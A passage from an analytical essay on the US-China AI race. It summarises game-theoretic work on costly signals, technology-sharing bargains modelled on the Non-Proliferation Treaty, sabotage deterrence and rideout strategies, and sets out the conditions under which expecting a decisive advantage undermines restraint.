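They consider the strategy promising mainly because a rival would have several doubts at once. To fear being trampled, it would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one and that the United States would want to trample it. If China put each of these at 70 per cent, given the ones before, the chance of being trampled would be 34 per cent, above the 25 per cent at which State B attacks in the last example. If American promises lowered the last figure to 50 per cent, the total would fall to just under 25 per cent,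 so a promise that China only half believed could prevent a war.

A rival that expected the United States to win the AI race would be much harder to reassure, for two reasons. The United States would have far more to gain from breaking its promises once it had its advantage, and its leaders might be replaced or might want different things once they had so much power. Patell and Guest call these the power shift and type shift problems.

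Their formal model shows how the first problem makes most signals ineffective. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only State A knows which. It sends a costly signal of good intentions, and State B decides whether to attack. If State B doesn't attack, State A gets its advantage and decides whether to use it. State B learns nothing from a signal whose cost State A bears in advance, because an aggressive government will bear that cost too in order to avoid a war and gain the chance to dominate. Such a government resembles the player in Kreps and colleagues' model who imitates a cooperative one for as long as doing so is beneficial.

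A penalty that State A would suffer only if it broke its promise is better, but it must be larger than what an aggressive government would gain by dominating its rival. If domination is worth 500 to such a government, a penalty of 400 won't deter it. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large, so Patell and Guest look for material penalties. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

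One objection is that a country with a decisive advantage could take the chips back by force or do without them. A loss that seems huge today might also be trivial to an economy transformed by AI. The host could destroy the chips as soon as an attack began, but that would only add to the attacker's losses.

Patell and Guest also discuss ways to make trampling impossible, such as AI systems that refuse to help with it or weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. These limits would be hard to prove. China would have to check that the known American systems had them, that nobody had removed them, that the United States had no secret systems without them, and that the limited systems wouldn't help build successors without them. Developers also can't yet make AI refuse reliably, even when they want to.

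The United States could take more modest steps now, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI models should behave, or giving Congress a greater say before a first strike. But new rules for weapons derived from AI might suggest that such weapons are close, and so frighten China when they were meant to reassure it. These steps would mostly help while China is still unsure, which is a reason to take them early.

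### Sharing technology so that the laggard can still race

Another approach is to keep the gap between the two states from growing. In the working draft *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager model a leader and a laggard that can each choose to do research in every period. Each discovery brings some benefit, but research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which ends the race. The first to reach it gains in every later period, and the other loses.

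The leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. But as its lead grows, the leader eventually no longer fears the laggard and can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and starts racing before the gap gets that large. The leader foresees that in turn and stops paying even earlier. Under some conditions, especially when discoveries come quickly, the same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so the deal fails from the start, much as restraint does in the general argument.

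Sharing technology can prevent this. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same size. The laggard does no research of its own, but it could start again at any time from as good a position as before, so its threat to resume racing remains as strong. Accidents are also less frequent, because only the leader experiments and the laggard receives technology that the leader has already tried.

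The leader keeps its final discovery, but neither side knows in advance which discovery will be the last. In one example, each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being transformative, and the leader makes a discovery in 40 per cent of periods, so the arrangement lasts 25 periods on average.

In that example, both states keep the bargain if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, the laggard prefers to race. If it is three or more behind, the leader stops sharing because it no longer needs to. Higher stakes can help preserve the bargain. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per period, no gap sustains it, because the leader has too little to fear from a race.

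The bargain can hold under some conditions even when the leader can't tell whether the laggard is secretly doing research, or when the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries. Stafford and Trager caution that real agreements would still need some ability to detect cheating on a large scale.

Their historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty guaranteed them access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. The treaty isn't the only reason, since many countries rely on the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Some studies find that civilian nuclear help makes a country more likely to seek the bomb, but one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme.

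The main objection to applying this bargain to great powers is that the laggard agrees to lose. It gets useful technology along the way, but the leader reaches transformative AI first, and the model ends there. A country that expected the winner to dominate it would need far more than access to the leader's older discoveries. The model also leaves out the possibility of the laggard attacking, which a desperate nuclear power could do. The bargain therefore suits a race in which the loser ends up poorer or weaker but still safe.

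It would also be hard to know whether the real gap was the right size. China may be seven months behind the United States, but nobody can say how many discoveries that gap represents. Washington is trying to limit what China can buy or copy, so it would have to reverse much of its policy to offer such a deal.

### Sabotage, and preparing to come second

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to stop anyone from winning the race. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would act before the state was beyond their reach, so it could not expect a final victory that would remove its reason for restraint now.

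RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr were among those who questioned the plan, in a 2025 commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. A RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examined the risk of preventive attack. Patell and Guest place Burdette and his colleagues at the low end of opinion about how likely such attacks are, and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. If Burdette is right, preventive war is less likely, but threats of sabotage are also less believable.

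The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one respect: a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody can see, while a saboteur has to act earlier, on an estimate of how close its rival is to success. If it acts too soon, it may start a war over an ordinary data centre, and if it waits too long, it has lost. The threat of sabotage also gives each state a reason to hide its best work, which makes the other side's estimates worse. And a state that gets used to sabotage may attack a rival merely to get ahead, as in Root's model.

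Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy, also from RAND, takes its name from nuclear planning, where a force that can ride out a first strike can still retaliate and so has no need to fire early. For AGI, the aim is to be able to survive if a rival builds it first. A state confident of this would have less reason to race or to attack a rival that was ahead. The strategy could include hiding missiles better and sending launch orders on paper, as Fearon suggests.

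The main objection is that nobody knows what a state would have to survive. Preparations against cyberattacks and drones may be useless against a weapon that no human has thought of. By definition, no preparation is enough against a decisive advantage. But preparations can help even if a government isn't certain it would survive. In the earlier example, State B attacks if it sees a 34 per cent chance of being trampled and an attack is sure to work. If better defences convinced it that it would survive one such attempt in three, the chance would fall to about 23 per cent and it would wait. Unlike the other proposals, these preparations don't require an agreement with the rival or proof of its good intentions, so a government could begin them alone.

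### When the argument goes through

Expecting a decisive advantage removes the strategic reason for restraint when several conditions all hold. The government must be nearly sure that AI will settle the rivalry, or believe that cutting corners would greatly improve its chance of winning. The end must be near or predictable enough that its rival has little time to respond to a breach. The loser must be unable to retaliate, recover or catch up, and the winner must be unable to make credible commitments. Leaders must also see defeat as about as bad as a shared disaster, or be almost certain that their rival will go ahead regardless.

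If these conditions hold, even a long record of keeping promises won't sustain restraint. But if the rival can protect itself, or the outcome is in real doubt, the first step of the argument is weaker, and the ordinary reasons for restraint still apply to most of what the two militaries do each year.

However, restraint can fail even if only one government believes the race will have a final winner. If Washington believes this and races, Beijing has to respond whatever it thinks about AGI. In a prisoner's dilemma, its best response is to abandon restraint too, so one government's mistaken belief can do as much damage as a correct belief held by both.
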